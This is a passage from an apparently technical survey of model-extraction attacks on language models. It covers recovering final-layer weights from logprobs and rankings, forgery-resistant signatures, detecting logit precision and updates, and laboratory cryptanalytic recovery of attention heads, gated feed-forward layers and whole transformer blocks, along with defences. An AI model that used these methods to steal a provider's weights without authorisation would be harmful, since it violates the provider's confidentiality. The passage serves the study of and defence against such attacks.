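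The proof assumes that the hidden vectors are Gaussian and that every token's logit varies by the same amount across prompts. The second assumption is necessary because doubling a token's row doubles its logits without changing any correlation. When Finlayson and colleagues checked real hidden vectors, they found them only roughly Gaussian. The second assumption held well for most tokens, but the logits of a small group varied less.

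The proof also doesn't account for the difference between two kinds of rank. The formula ranks a token's logit against the same token's logits on other prompts, whereas the API ranks the token against other tokens on one prompt. In a vocabulary of two tokens, the API would always rank one first and the other second, regardless of their logits. The two kinds of rank can nearly agree in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, but the guarantee is weaker than the theorem suggests.

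In practice, Finlayson and colleagues used a faster method. They subtracted the average place from every ranking, stacked the results in a matrix and applied the same singular value decomposition as in the attack on logits. This works when most correlations are small, because the formula is then nearly linear.

They tested it on a version of Pythia 70M, which has a hidden dimension of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,304, using both artificial Gaussian hidden vectors and real ones from text. The singular values dropped sharply after the 512th. With full rankings, the recovered layer was closer to the true one than the final layer of another Pythia 70M trained on a slightly different version of the same data.

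Collecting more rankings improves the estimate but probably can't make it exact. Real hidden vectors don't satisfy the assumptions, so some error remains even with unlimited data. Even with Gaussian vectors, the error fell so slowly that getting it close to zero would apparently take an exponential number of rankings.

A provider can weaken the attack by returning only the top k tokens. The attacker must then give all other tokens the same rank, which erases most of the correlations. For Pythia 70M, the recovered layer became closer to the true layer than a sibling model's layer was only when k reached about 16,000, almost a third of the vocabulary. Finlayson and colleagues suggest setting k equal to the hidden dimension, which is 4,096 for Olmo 3 8B. At that setting, the layer recovered from Olmo was still further from the true one than a comparison model's layer was. This limit would reveal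 the model's hidden dimension but keep the final layer's weights hidden, at least from this attack, though a better method might need fewer tokens.

### Identifying a model by its rankings

The same constraint lets people check which model produced an output. In the four-token model used earlier, A's logit is always the average of C's and D's, so A always ranks between them. Only eight of the 24 possible rankings satisfy this. A ranking that starts with A, for example, must come from a different model.

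In larger models, the possible rankings are a far smaller fraction of all the ways to order the tokens. A final layer with h = 400 and 32,000 tokens can produce about 10²⁶⁰⁸ rankings, out of roughly 10¹³⁰²⁷¹ orderings. Two models are therefore extremely unlikely to share a full ranking by chance. Finlayson and colleagues call the set of rankings a model can produce its ranking signature.

Linear programming can test whether a set of weights could have produced a given ranking by searching for a hidden vector that yields it. In one experiment, 100 rankings were collected from a late training checkpoint of Pythia 70M, and the checkpoint was trained for one more step, which changed no weight by more than 0.000122. The updated model could not have produced any of the full rankings.

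Short lists of top tokens are much less distinctive. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, proved that even a random final layer can produce accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. For Pythia 70M, half of the 100 rankings became impossible for the sibling model by the top 370 tokens (k = 370). An API that returned between 370 and 16,000 tokens could therefore reveal enough to tell this model from its sibling, but too little for the attack to recover its final layer well. Olmo 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version are harder to tell apart. The one ranking tested required the top 2,481 tokens, and checking each candidate k took two to three minutes.

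### Why a ranking signature is hard to forge

An attacker who has recovered an approximate final layer still can't reproduce the signature. At around k = 360 to 390, rankings from the best estimate of Pythia 70M's layer typically became impossible for the real model, or the real model's rankings became impossible for the estimate. The estimate was close by ordinary measures of error, but tiny errors change which full rankings are possible.

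Finlayson and colleagues also proved that finding a matrix that allows a given set of rankings is NP-hard. More precisely, it is ∃ℝ-hard, which means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

The proof uses models with h = 2, where each token's row is a point on a plane. As the hidden vector turns through half a circle, neighbouring tokens in the ranking swap places, and each pair swaps exactly once. Some sequences of rankings follow this rule even though no arrangement of points can produce them, and the smallest example has five tokens. Deciding whether any arrangement produces a given sequence is known to be ∃ℝ-hard, and an efficient forging algorithm would solve that problem.

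This describes the worst case, and nobody knows how hard typical cases are. In a small experiment, the researchers tried to fit a matrix with 128 tokens and h = 64 to rankings from a random target. Gradient descent, the usual training method, generally failed with more than 50 rankings. With 48, it succeeded in three of five attempts, but none of the three resulting matrices could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the target.

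### The ellipsoid as a secret key

Full logprobs offer another signature, because normalisation confines a model's outputs to an ellipsoid. The outputs of the earlier toy model lie on the ellipse u²/4 + v² = 1, where u and v are the logits of A and B. The output (1.2, 0.8) satisfies this equation, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, but (1, 1) gives 1.25 and does not. Someone who knew only the model's image could calculate logits for C and D to match (1, 1), but the resulting output would still be off the ellipse.

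In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson and colleagues tried this on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss. They first adjusted each model's outputs to fit the other models' images, so that the models could be told apart only by their ellipsoids. The outputs were always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The test even distinguished Olmo 2 from its own second-to-last checkpoint.

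The only known way to forge such an output is to recover the ellipsoid first, which is impractical for large models. But this protection is weaker in theory than the ranking signature's, because recovering the ellipsoid takes polynomial time and the number of queries grows only slightly faster than h³ if the API returns a few logprobs at a time.

Finlayson and colleagues compare the ellipsoid to the secret key in a message authentication code, which lets two people who share a key check that a message is genuine. A provider could give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a customer sued over a harmful output and the provider denied producing it, the third party could check the output's logprobs against the ellipsoid. The provider would have to trust that party with some of its parameters, since the ellipsoid reveals everything about the final layer except an unknown rotation.

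The check also covers only one token position at a time, so a forger could splice genuine outputs from different prompts into a text the model never wrote. A database of every output could expose this but would be expensive to maintain. Another option is to reconstruct the prompt behind each output, which logprobs often make possible, and see whether the prompts are consistent with each other.

The two papers mean different things by forgery. In the ellipsoid paper, the forger has to produce a new output that passes the test, while in the ranking paper, the forger has to build a final layer that allows the same rankings as the original. A forger with such a layer could fake outputs, but neither paper rules out an easier way to fake a single output without it. The hardness proof therefore shows that the layer is hard to build, but not that a single ranking is equally hard to fake.

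### Numerical precision from 20 logprobs

The rounding of a few logprobs can reveal which number format a model uses for its logits. APIs usually return logprobs as 32-bit numbers, but the model may have calculated its logits in a coarser format such as BF16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (2026), Zhang, Rando and colleagues used this rounding to identify the logit formats of production models.

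Softmax hides the logits' low-precision format by subtracting the same higher-precision number from each one. Here are five logprobs from the worked example, with 3.137399 added back to each.

| Token | Returned logprob | After adding 3.137399 | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| New line | −1.012399 | 2.125 | 17/8 |
| "I" | −2.371774 | 0.765625 | 49/64 |
| Space | −2.828806 | 0.308594 | 79/256 |
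| "You" | −3.793649 | −0.656250 | −21/32 |
| "It" | −4.059275 | −0.921875 | −59/64 |

Adding the shift to each of the five logprobs gives a number that BF16 can represent, apart from tiny rounding errors. The attacker doesn't know the shift in advance but can find one quickly. BF16 has only 65,536 possible values, so the first logprob leaves at most 65,536 possible shifts, and the attacker discards any that don't work for the other tokens. The attacker tests the coarsest formats first, and if a shift works for every token, the logits probably had the format being tested. The chance that 20 BF16 logits would all fit an 8-bit format by accident is about 10⁻³⁰.

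The search finds the number format of the logits but may not find their values. In the table, a shift larger by 1/64 also turns all five logprobs into BF16 numbers, so the shift that recovers the original logits remains uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues first simulated several formats on the open model GPT-Neo-125M. The method's main error was mistaking one 8-bit format for a similar one, which happened in 11% of cases. The team then sent 100 simple prompts to each of ten production models.

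| Detected format | Prompts that agreed | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | All 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo |
| BF16 | All 100 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini |
| BF16 | 98 of 100 | GPT-4.1 nano |
| BF16 | 97 of 100 | GPT-4o |

No provider has confirmed these results. The BF16 findings are strong evidence of the logits' format, because so many numbers would rarely fit a coarse format by chance. The 32-bit findings are weaker evidence. The method returns 32-bit whenever no coarser format fits, which could also happen if the provider scaled BF16 logits using 32-bit arithmetic. Neither result establishes the format of the weights or the earlier layers.

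Zhang and colleagues consider this a minor leak, and a provider could stop it by adding a little random noise to the logprobs. The leak could still help customers notice that a provider had switched to a cheaper way of running a model.

Rounding can sometimes expose parameters too. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) worked with an API that returned only tokens but let users set a logit bias. They used rounding to recover the common level of the logits, and they extracted the final layer of a 260,000-parameter model up to an unknown change of basis.

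### Size and updates from even less

One logprob per answer is enough to estimate a model's hidden dimension, although it takes an enormous number of answers. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) assumed an API with no logit bias that reports a logprob only for the token it samples. They sent odd strings of characters at a high temperature so that the model would sample from much of its vocabulary. After sampling each prompt many times, they kept the tokens that appeared for nearly all the prompts, arranged their logprobs in a matrix and estimated the hidden dimension from the matrix's rank.

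Across 32 open models, the estimates were off by 23% on average. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 128 helped make four of them exactly right. Ellis and colleagues then estimated the number of layers and parameters in each model from the time it took to produce its first token. For models with at least three billion parameters, those estimates were off by about 53% on average.

For models with billions of parameters, the attack needs more than 200 billion tokens. At $1 per million tokens, a rough estimate of the model's size would cost over $200,000. The attack recovers numbers that describe the architecture, but no weights.

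Detecting an update takes far less data. The image test described earlier needs logprobs for the full vocabulary, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used only the top logprobs for one output token. They sent the single letter "x" repeatedly and compared each token's average logprob between two periods. They used averages because identical requests often return slightly different logprobs.

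In tests on variants of five open models, tracking logprobs over time could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. Checking a model every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for one method that analyses text. But the test doesn't show whether a change in the logprobs came from new weights, a new hidden prompt or different hardware.

### What top-K answers leave open

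Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, calculated how much uncertainty remains when an API returns scores for only the K most likely tokens. They measured it as the greatest total variation distance between any two probability distributions that fit the API's answer. This distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no tokens in common.

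If the API returns raw logits, the greatest distance is

U_K = (V − K)e^τ / (Z + (V − K)e^τ),

where V is the vocabulary size, τ is the lowest logit returned and Z is the sum of e raised to each returned logit. The formula follows from the fact that no hidden token can have a logit above τ.

The toy model has logits of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and −1 for "fish". If the API returns only the logit of "cat", each hidden token could have a logit as high as 2, which would make all three tokens equally likely. The hidden tokens could therefore have anywhere from none to two-thirds of the probability, so the greatest distance, U₁, is 0.667. If the API returns the logprob of "cat" instead, the attacker knows that its probability is 0.705 and that the other two share the remaining 0.295. Only the split between them is unknown, so U₁ falls to 0.295.

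Nie and colleagues found an average U₂₀ of 0.908 for a small Qwen3 model trained on mathematics problems. When the OpenAI and Google APIs return token scores, they return logprobs, so the relevant figure for them is the probability of the hidden tokens, which averaged only 0.176 for this model.

The proof treats each token position separately, but attacks on the final layer combine logits from thousands of prompts and exploit the fact that these logits span only h dimensions. Large uncertainty at each position therefore doesn't guarantee that the parameters are safe. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that attacks might do better than their limit suggests if they use this structure or choose each query based on earlier answers.

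Combining full logprobs from many prompts can in theory reveal more than the final layer. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) proved in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* that an efficient algorithm can learn to imitate any model whose logits, across many combinations of prompts and continuations, are close enough to a low-rank matrix. The algorithm produces a new model with a similar output distribution but a much simpler internal structure, so it doesn't recover the original's weights. It also needs logits much closer to low rank than those Golowich and colleagues measured in a real language model.

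Hiding logits is an even weaker defence against copying a model's skills. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned their Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems, which raised its score from 4.0% to 44.6%. They then trained copies of the base model on different kinds of output.

| What the copy learned from | Score | Share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the top tokens | 8.8% | 12% |
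| Scores for all tokens | 26.9% | 56% |
| 2,000 written solutions | 43.0% | 96% |

The copies had an advantage because they started from the same base model as the target. Even so, training on the written solutions, which any text API would return, improved the copy far more than training on the full logits did. This distillation reproduced almost all of the target's new skill without computing any of its parameters.

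## Recovering attention and feed-forward layers in the laboratory

In 2024 Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond the final layer. In 2026 several groups made progress by attacking the other parts of a transformer separately. By December, researchers had recovered a complete transformer block and small models with several blocks.

These laboratory results relied on giving the attacker much more access than a text API does. The attacker sends vectors of real numbers, rather than text, directly into the part under attack and receives its raw numerical output, usually a whole vector at a time. The attacker also knows the architecture, including the number of neurons or attention heads.

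### Inside a transformer block

A transformer keeps a running vector for each token and passes it through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which mixes in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small network with one hidden layer that processes each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the running vector through what is called a residual connection. Before each part, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a roughly fixed length.

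The attention part contains several heads. To update the last token, each head computes a score for every token in the sequence, and softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of the tokens' vectors and transforms it. The attention part sums the results from all the heads.

Each head stores four matrices: query (Q), key (K), value (V) and output (O). If x is the last token's normalised vector, written as a row, the score of another token y is xQKᵀyᵀ divided by a constant, and y contributes yVO to the average. Only the products QKᵀ and VO affect the result, so the attacker tries to recover one score matrix and one value matrix per head. These matrices also absorb the normalisation step's learned scale factors. A block rebuilt from them gives the same outputs as the original.

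### Curvature instead of kinks

Many language models use smooth activation functions, such as GELU and SiLU, which have no kinks for an attacker to find. SiLU, defined as SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z), resembles a ReLU with a rounded corner. It is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z.

Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations*, used this resemblance to recover weights and biases. Their attack covers activations that become nearly linear outside a narrow region. It compares the zones on either side of that region and uses higher-order derivatives, which don't require a kink. For several activations, they found signatures easier to recover than with ReLU. They could also identify an unknown activation function.

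An attacker can also measure how the output curves. The output of a neuron that computes φ(w·x) curves only along its weight vector w. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, equals φ″(w·x) times wwᵀ, which contains the product of every pair of weights. For the weights (2, 1), wwᵀ has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 1), both multiples of the weight vector.

A layer with many neurons produces a mixture of such tables. The tables are the same for every output, but their proportions differ because each output weights the neurons differently. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with weights (2, 1) and (1, −1), and two outputs.

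| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian of output 1 | (5, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Hessian of output 2 | (7, −1) | (−1, 4) |
| Output 2 minus output 1 | (2, −2) | (−2, 2) |
| 3 × output 1 minus output 2 | (8, 4) | (4, 2) |

The attacker measures the two Hessians and searches for combinations of them in which one row is a multiple of the other. Apart from rescaling, there are only two such combinations, and they give the directions of the weight vectors, (1, −1) and (2, 1). The vectors' lengths are still unknown, and so are their signs, because w and −w have the same table of products.

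The attacker measures curvature along one input with the same three queries used for the bend at a ReLU kink, but divides by the square of the step. The curvature between two inputs takes four queries. A complete Hessian for d inputs therefore takes 2d² + 1 queries. Each query returns the full output vector, so the same queries give the Hessian of every output.

*Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) tests a curvature-based attack on small vision transformers that the researchers had trained on CIFAR-10. Each feed-forward layer had 64 inputs and 128 neurons, so one set of measurements took 8,193 queries. The attacker sent vectors into the layer after the normalisation step, because normalisation would have added its own curvature. The residual connection didn't affect the measurements, because adding a known input to the output doesn't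 change the output's curvature.

From one set of queries, they calculated 16 mixtures and approximately recovered the neurons' directions. The average cosine between a recovered direction and the true one was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU, corresponding to angles of about 23 and 20 degrees. This recovery was far less exact than in the attacks on ReLU networks. They then kept these directions fixed, fitted the layer's other parameters to further queries, and replaced the original layer with the copy. The resulting classifiers agreed with the originals on more than 92% of images and lost at most 1.24 percentage points of accuracy. The fitted parameters probably compensated for some of the error in the directions.

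Hasan and Vassilev also tested rounding and noise as defences. Both do more damage when the step is small, because the calculation divides the error they add by the square of the step. Each defence initially made recovery much worse, but a larger step brought the average cosine back to 0.919 with rounding and 0.908 with noise. The attacker can't keep increasing the step, because the measurement eventually stops reflecting the curvature at a single point.

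### Gated layers from Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Many current language models use a gated feed-forward layer, in which each hidden neuron multiplies two weighted sums:

SiLU(g·x) × (u·x).

The weights in g are the gate weights, and those in u are the value weights. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, Shi and Fu (2026) attacked layers of this kind from real language models. They ran each layer on its own, so the attacker could choose its input and read its output.

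The gate weights appear in the Hessian as ggᵀ, while the value weights appear only in products with gate weights. Shi and Fu could therefore find the gate directions with a search like the one above. To find the rest, they queried each input x together with −x. Suppose a neuron has a single input, a value weight of 3, and a gate weight of either 2 or −2.

| Gate weight | Output at x = 1 | Output at x = −1 | Half the difference | Half the sum |
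|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.285 | 0.715 | 2.285 | 3 |
| −2 | −0.715 | −5.285 | 2.285 | −3 |

The difference doesn't depend on the sign of the gate weight, so the attacker can use it to find the sizes of the weights first. For small x, half the difference is about ¼g²u·x³, which gives g²u = 12. For large x, it is about ½|g|u·x², which gives |g|u = 6. Dividing 12 by 6 gives |g| = 2, so u = 3. The sum then gives the sign of g. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the attacker uses the same principle but solves for all of them together.

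Measuring curvature uses the most queries. Shi and Fu measured it at 64 points. Doing this for all 1,024 inputs of a Qwen layer would have required 268 million queries, so they started with 192 inputs and about 9.4 million queries. They then added the remaining inputs in groups, measuring curvature in only a few directions for each. The attacks used 9.9 to 28.5 million queries, which would take 27 hours to 33 days if sent one after another at 10 to 100 milliseconds each.

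| Layer | Part recovered | Target's arithmetic | Median error of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | All 1,024 inputs, 128 of 1,024 outputs | 64-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 256 of 2,048 inputs, 128 outputs | 64-bit | 0.002 |
| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | All 1,152 inputs and outputs | 64-bit | 0.005 |
| T5-v1.1-small, one layer | 192 inputs, 512 outputs | 32-bit | 0.003 |
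| AMD-Llama-135M, one layer | 192 inputs, 768 outputs | TF32, a reduced-precision format | 0.009 |
| Kshana-170M, one layer | 192 inputs, 576 outputs | FP16 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, one layer | 192 inputs, 512 outputs | BF16 | 0.046 |

The errors are relative, so 0.046 means the copy's output typically differed from the original's by 4.6%. The models differ in size and activation, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of precision. In a more controlled test, Shi and Fu ran the same Qwen layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded only its output. The median error was 0.8% with 32-bit outputs, 1.9% with FP16 and 8.0% with BF16. For BF16, they had to increase the step from 0.003 to 5 and relax their test for accepting a direction. Even then, they found only 2,975 candidates for the layer's 3,072 neurons.

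A small output error doesn't mean that the attacker has recovered the stored weights. The scaling symmetry applies to a neuron's value weights and outgoing weights, so many sets of weights fit equally well. In the low-precision runs, Shi and Fu tried 513 scales for each neuron and kept the one that required the least rounding to fit the weights to the model's storage format. None of these runs recovered every stored value. In the BF16 run on Qwen, only 2.2% of the recovered weights matched exactly, and the worst recovered gate direction was almost at right angles to the true one.

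Higher precision made the recovery much more accurate. When the Qwen layers ran in 64-bit arithmetic, between 84% and 97% of the recovered weights in each matrix were equal to the stored value or one rounding step away. In another experiment, with 512 of the Llama layer's inputs, 81% of the recovered weights matched exactly.

### Separating attention heads

A single attention head is easier to recover than a feed-forward layer. According to Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra and colleagues showed earlier in 2026 that the number of queries needed grows only with d², where d is the length of a token's vector, and that no query needs more than two tokens. The attacker sees one number per query, so a vector v replaces the value matrix. With score matrix W, token x has the score xᵀWq when the last token is q.

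The calculation resembles the 2016 attack on logistic regression. When a sequence contains only one token, that token gets all the weight, so the output is its dot product with v. If v is (3, 1), for example, the single-token queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 3 and 1. The attacker then sends the tokens (1, 1) and (1, 0) together, whose values are 4 and 3. If the output is 3.881, the first token has a weight of 0.881. The log-odds of 0.881 are 2, which is the difference between the two tokens' scores and equals the entry in the second row and first column of W. Other pairs of tokens give the other entries.

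With several heads, the attacker sees only the sum of their outputs. Kim and Kim separate the heads by repeating a token. The attacker sends one altered token followed by m copies of the last token, and subtracts the output for the last token alone. The result is

c₁r₁ / (m + r₁) + c₂r₂ / (m + r₂) + …

with one term for each head. In each term, r is e raised to the difference between the scores of the altered and repeated tokens, and c is the difference between their values. The copies draw weight away from the altered token, at a rate that depends on the head. Suppose one head has r = 2 and c = 3, and another has r = 5 and c = 1.

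| Copies, m | Head 1 | Head 2 | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 0.833 | 2.833 |
| 2 | 1.500 | 0.714 | 2.214 |
| 3 | 1.200 | 0.625 | 1.825 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.556 | 1.556 |

With two heads, the four numbers in the last column determine both values of r and both values of c. In general, H heads require 2H such queries.

This doesn't show which values from different experiments belong to the same head. The attacker therefore alters the token in one direction, then in another, and then in both at once. If a head's score differences are 0.7 and 0.2 in the first two experiments, its difference in the third must be 0.9. Values from different heads almost never add up this way.

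For H heads and vectors of length d, the complete attack takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries when the attacker knows the number of heads. For eight heads and vectors of length 64, that is 131,057 queries of at most 17 tokens each. Kim and Kim proved that with exact arithmetic and randomly chosen queries, the attack recovers every distinguishable head with probability one. If two heads have the same score matrix, they always give the tokens the same weights, so the attacker can recover only the sum of their value vectors.

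The method is sensitive to rounding. If the two values of r were 2 and 2.001, the heads would respond to extra copies in almost the same way, and a tiny error could change the answer completely. Kim and Kim showed that the heads being different is not enough to guarantee a general limit on how much an error can grow. They used 180-digit arithmetic for their calculations, but also tested answers rounded to 64 bits.

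The attack also extends to attention followed by a ReLU feed-forward layer without biases. The attacker sends a sequence, then the same sequence with every token vector negated. The attention weights stay the same because both vectors in each score change sign, but the attention output changes sign. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the second answer from the first removes the feed-forward layer's nonlinearity. This subtraction alone would not work on a typical transformer block, where gated layers, normalisation and residual connections complicate the result.

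### A complete block in four stages

Shi and Fu left open how an attacker could obtain a feed-forward layer's inputs and outputs without direct access to that layer. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) solved this problem for a single transformer block in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*. Their attacker chooses the block's input vectors but sees only its output vector for the last token. The block has two normalisation steps, two residual connections, several attention heads, and a feed-forward part that uses either ReLU with biases or gates without biases.

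If z is the last token's vector after attention, the block returns z plus the feed-forward layer's output for the normalised z. At first the attacker knows neither term. The attack begins with inputs that make attention very simple.

The first stage recovers the sum of the value matrices. If the last token is the zero vector, its score with every token is zero, so every head gives all tokens equal weight. Suppose a sequence has eight tokens, some of them copies of one vector and the rest zeros. Replacing zeros with copies makes z longer but doesn't change its direction. Normalisation removes nearly all the difference in length, so the feed-forward part receives almost the same input each time. If one coordinate of the output is 5.5 with two copies, 6.0 with four and 6.5 with six, the feed-forward part contributes a constant 5, and attention contributes 0.25 per copy.

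Repeating this for d independent directions gives the sum of all the heads' value matrices. A further calculation corrects for the small changes that normalisation leaves behind. For gated layers, Zheng and colleagues instead send pairs of very small, opposite vectors. Half the difference between the two outputs contains almost nothing from the feed-forward part, so the attacker can obtain the attention part's contribution from it.

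Stage 2 targets the feed-forward part. When a sequence contains only one token, every head gives it a weight of 1, whatever the score matrices are, so the attacker can calculate z from the sum found in stage 1. Subtracting z from the block's output leaves the feed-forward part's output for a known input.

Zheng and colleagues train a network wider than the target on the input-output pairs, since training one of the correct width often gets stuck in a poor local minimum. They don't search for kinks or measure curvature with tiny steps, because low-precision rounding would obscure both. In the ReLU version, the wider network has twice as many neurons as the target, and several may represent the same boundary. The attacker merges these duplicates, keeps the most important boundaries, works out which side of each is active, and trains the resulting smaller network further. In the gated version,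 the attacker calculates curvature from the wider network's weights and then follows much of Shi and Fu's method.

The third stage targets the individual heads. An attacker who knows the feed-forward part can work backwards from the block's output to z. More than one z may fit a single output, so the attacker also sends the negated sequence, which changes z to −z, and looks for a value that fits both outputs. The search starts from a sequence of identical tokens, for which z is already known, and moves gradually to the sequence of interest. Subtracting the last token's original vector from z gives the attention output.

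To separate the heads, the attacker first uses sequences arranged symmetrically around the last token to measure how each head responds to one chosen direction. These measurements let the attacker choose pairs of two-token sequences in which the contributions of all heads but one cancel, and recover the remaining head's value matrix. The attacker then calculates the scores from the token weights, using much the same log-odds calculation as before. A head's score matrix has limited rank because it is the product of two thin matrices. In the largest block, each score matrix had 256 rows and columns but a rank of at most 32, so measuring it along 64 directions on each side was enough.

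**Stage 4: refinement.** Finally, the attacker adjusts the recovered parameters to match the outputs of the complete block, first the attention matrices alone and then the attention and feed-forward parameters together. This corrects errors left by the earlier stages. Only the first adjustment needs new queries, and the second reuses the answers to them.

Zheng and colleagues ran the attack 72 times on blocks of five sizes, and every run succeeded. They measured the copies' errors on 256 random sequences of five tokens. The table compares the largest relative error in any run with the largest that rounding to the same format can cause in a single number of ordinary size.

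| Target's arithmetic | Largest error of a copied block | Largest rounding error in one number |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 32-bit | 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| FP16 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| BF16 | 0.0082 | 0.0039 |

The FP16 and BF16 copies were therefore about as accurate as the targets' rounding allowed. Individual parameters could be less accurate. With BF16, the worst neuron had an error of 3.1% in the largest ReLU block and 8.9% in the smallest.

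The largest gated block had 1,049,088 parameters and took 268,088 queries to recover in most formats, or 0.26 per parameter. The largest ReLU block had 788,224 parameters and took 368,432 queries, or 0.47 per parameter. Each query returned a vector of 256 numbers, so the attacker received about 65 numbers per parameter for the gated block and 120 for the ReLU block. The query counts are therefore not directly comparable with those of the 2020 attack on an MNIST network, which took about 30 queries per parameter.

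All the blocks had random weights, which may have made them easier to attack. Similarly, Foerster and colleagues had found ReLU networks trained on random data easier to recover than those trained on real images. Zheng and colleagues also left out positional encodings, which mark the order of a transformer's tokens. At the largest size, they tested only one random target of each type and format.

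### Attacks on several blocks

In November 2026 Lin and colleagues published an attack on transformers with several blocks, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers*. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the target has normalisation, residual connections, gated feed-forward layers and rotary positional encodings (a common way of representing token order) that the attacker knows. The attacker changes the scale of the inputs to separate the layers, then works out how the layers interact from how the outputs respond. The attack produces a functionally equivalent model.

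Lin and colleagues' attacker sees the final running vector of every token, whereas Zheng and colleagues' sees only the last token's. The experiments used small, synthetic models and ran the target model in 128-bit arithmetic, which is accurate to about 34 decimal digits. The attack handles multiple blocks, unlike the single-block attack, but it has not been shown to work with the rounding errors of ordinary arithmetic.

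| Attack | Target | What the attacker sees | Weights in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and Vassilev | One feed-forward layer | The layer's output vector | Small trained vision transformers |
| Shi and Fu | One gated feed-forward layer | The layer's output vector | Layers from real language models |
| Kim and Kim | One attention layer, optionally with a ReLU layer | One number for the last token | Small synthetic models |
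| Zheng and colleagues | One complete block | The last token's output vector | Random, up to about a million parameters |
| Lin and colleagues | Several blocks | Every token's final running vector | Small synthetic models |

Secure inference lets a customer use a model without revealing the input to the provider or the weights to the customer. To save computation, some protocols reveal the model's intermediate values in shuffled order. Li, Wang and colleagues (*On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, 2026) found a way to align the shuffled values and used them to recover weights from Pythia-70M and GPT-2 for about $1 in queries.

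## How far query-based recovery is from stealing the weights

By late 2026, published attacks had recovered only the final projection layer of a production language model through its ordinary API. In LLaMA 65B, this layer has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's parameters. For a layer this size, the attack also leaves an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix unknown, which has 67 million entries, about a quarter as many as the layer.

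The final layer holds a smaller share of the parameters in larger models, because its size grows in proportion to the hidden dimension, while the size of each transformer block grows with the square of that dimension. The final layer makes up about 37% of Pythia 70M but only 2% of LLaMA 7B.

### What the final layer gives an attacker

The attacker learns the model's width, which usually increases with its total size, and can compare the widths of different models from the same provider. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the recovered layer might also make other attacks on the model easier, and that changes in it could reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works. For example, if the layer stays the same after a customer fine-tunes the model, the service probably trains only earlier layers.

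The recovered layer can't generate text, because an attacker without the rest of the model can't compute the hidden vector for a new prompt.

The attacker can't simply repeat the attack one layer down. The attack works because the logits span only h dimensions. The earlier layers use nonlinear functions, and their outputs have no more dimensions than the hidden vector, so there is no drop in the singular values to look for. In a blog post about the attack, Carlini and colleagues said it probably could not be extended to the entire model, or at least not directly.

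### The five obstacles of 2024

Carlini and colleagues listed five obstacles that prevented the earlier attacks on ReLU networks from scaling to production language models. By December 2026, researchers had overcome three of them, but only in the laboratory.

| Obstacle | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inputs are tokens | Still standing |
| Activations other than ReLU | Overcome in the laboratory |
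| Attention, normalisation and residual connections | Overcome in the laboratory, for single blocks and small models |
| Size | Still standing |
| Limited precision | Overcome in the laboratory, for single blocks |

In the laboratory attacks, the attacker can send vectors instead of tokens. Zheng and colleagues' attack on a complete block uses zero vectors and pairs of exactly opposite vectors, which a customer of a text API can't send. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one-token prompts can put only 100,000 different vectors into the first block. The attacker doesn't know these vectors, because the matrix that assigns one to each token is also secret.

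Some weights may also be impossible to determine from token inputs. Zheng and colleagues point out that normalisation keeps a feed-forward layer's inputs inside a ball, so a ReLU neuron whose boundary lies outside the ball never switches between active and inactive. Real prompts reach only isolated points within the ball, so the boundaries of more neurons could go undetected.

Images might loosen this restriction, since an attacker can adjust pixels in small steps. But a pixel usually has only 256 levels per colour, and an image encoder processes the image before the language model does. None of the 2026 attacks on transformer blocks uses images.

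The attacks by Hasan and Vassilev and by Shi and Fu showed that smooth and gated activations are no longer a serious barrier in themselves, though both attacks needed direct access to the layer.

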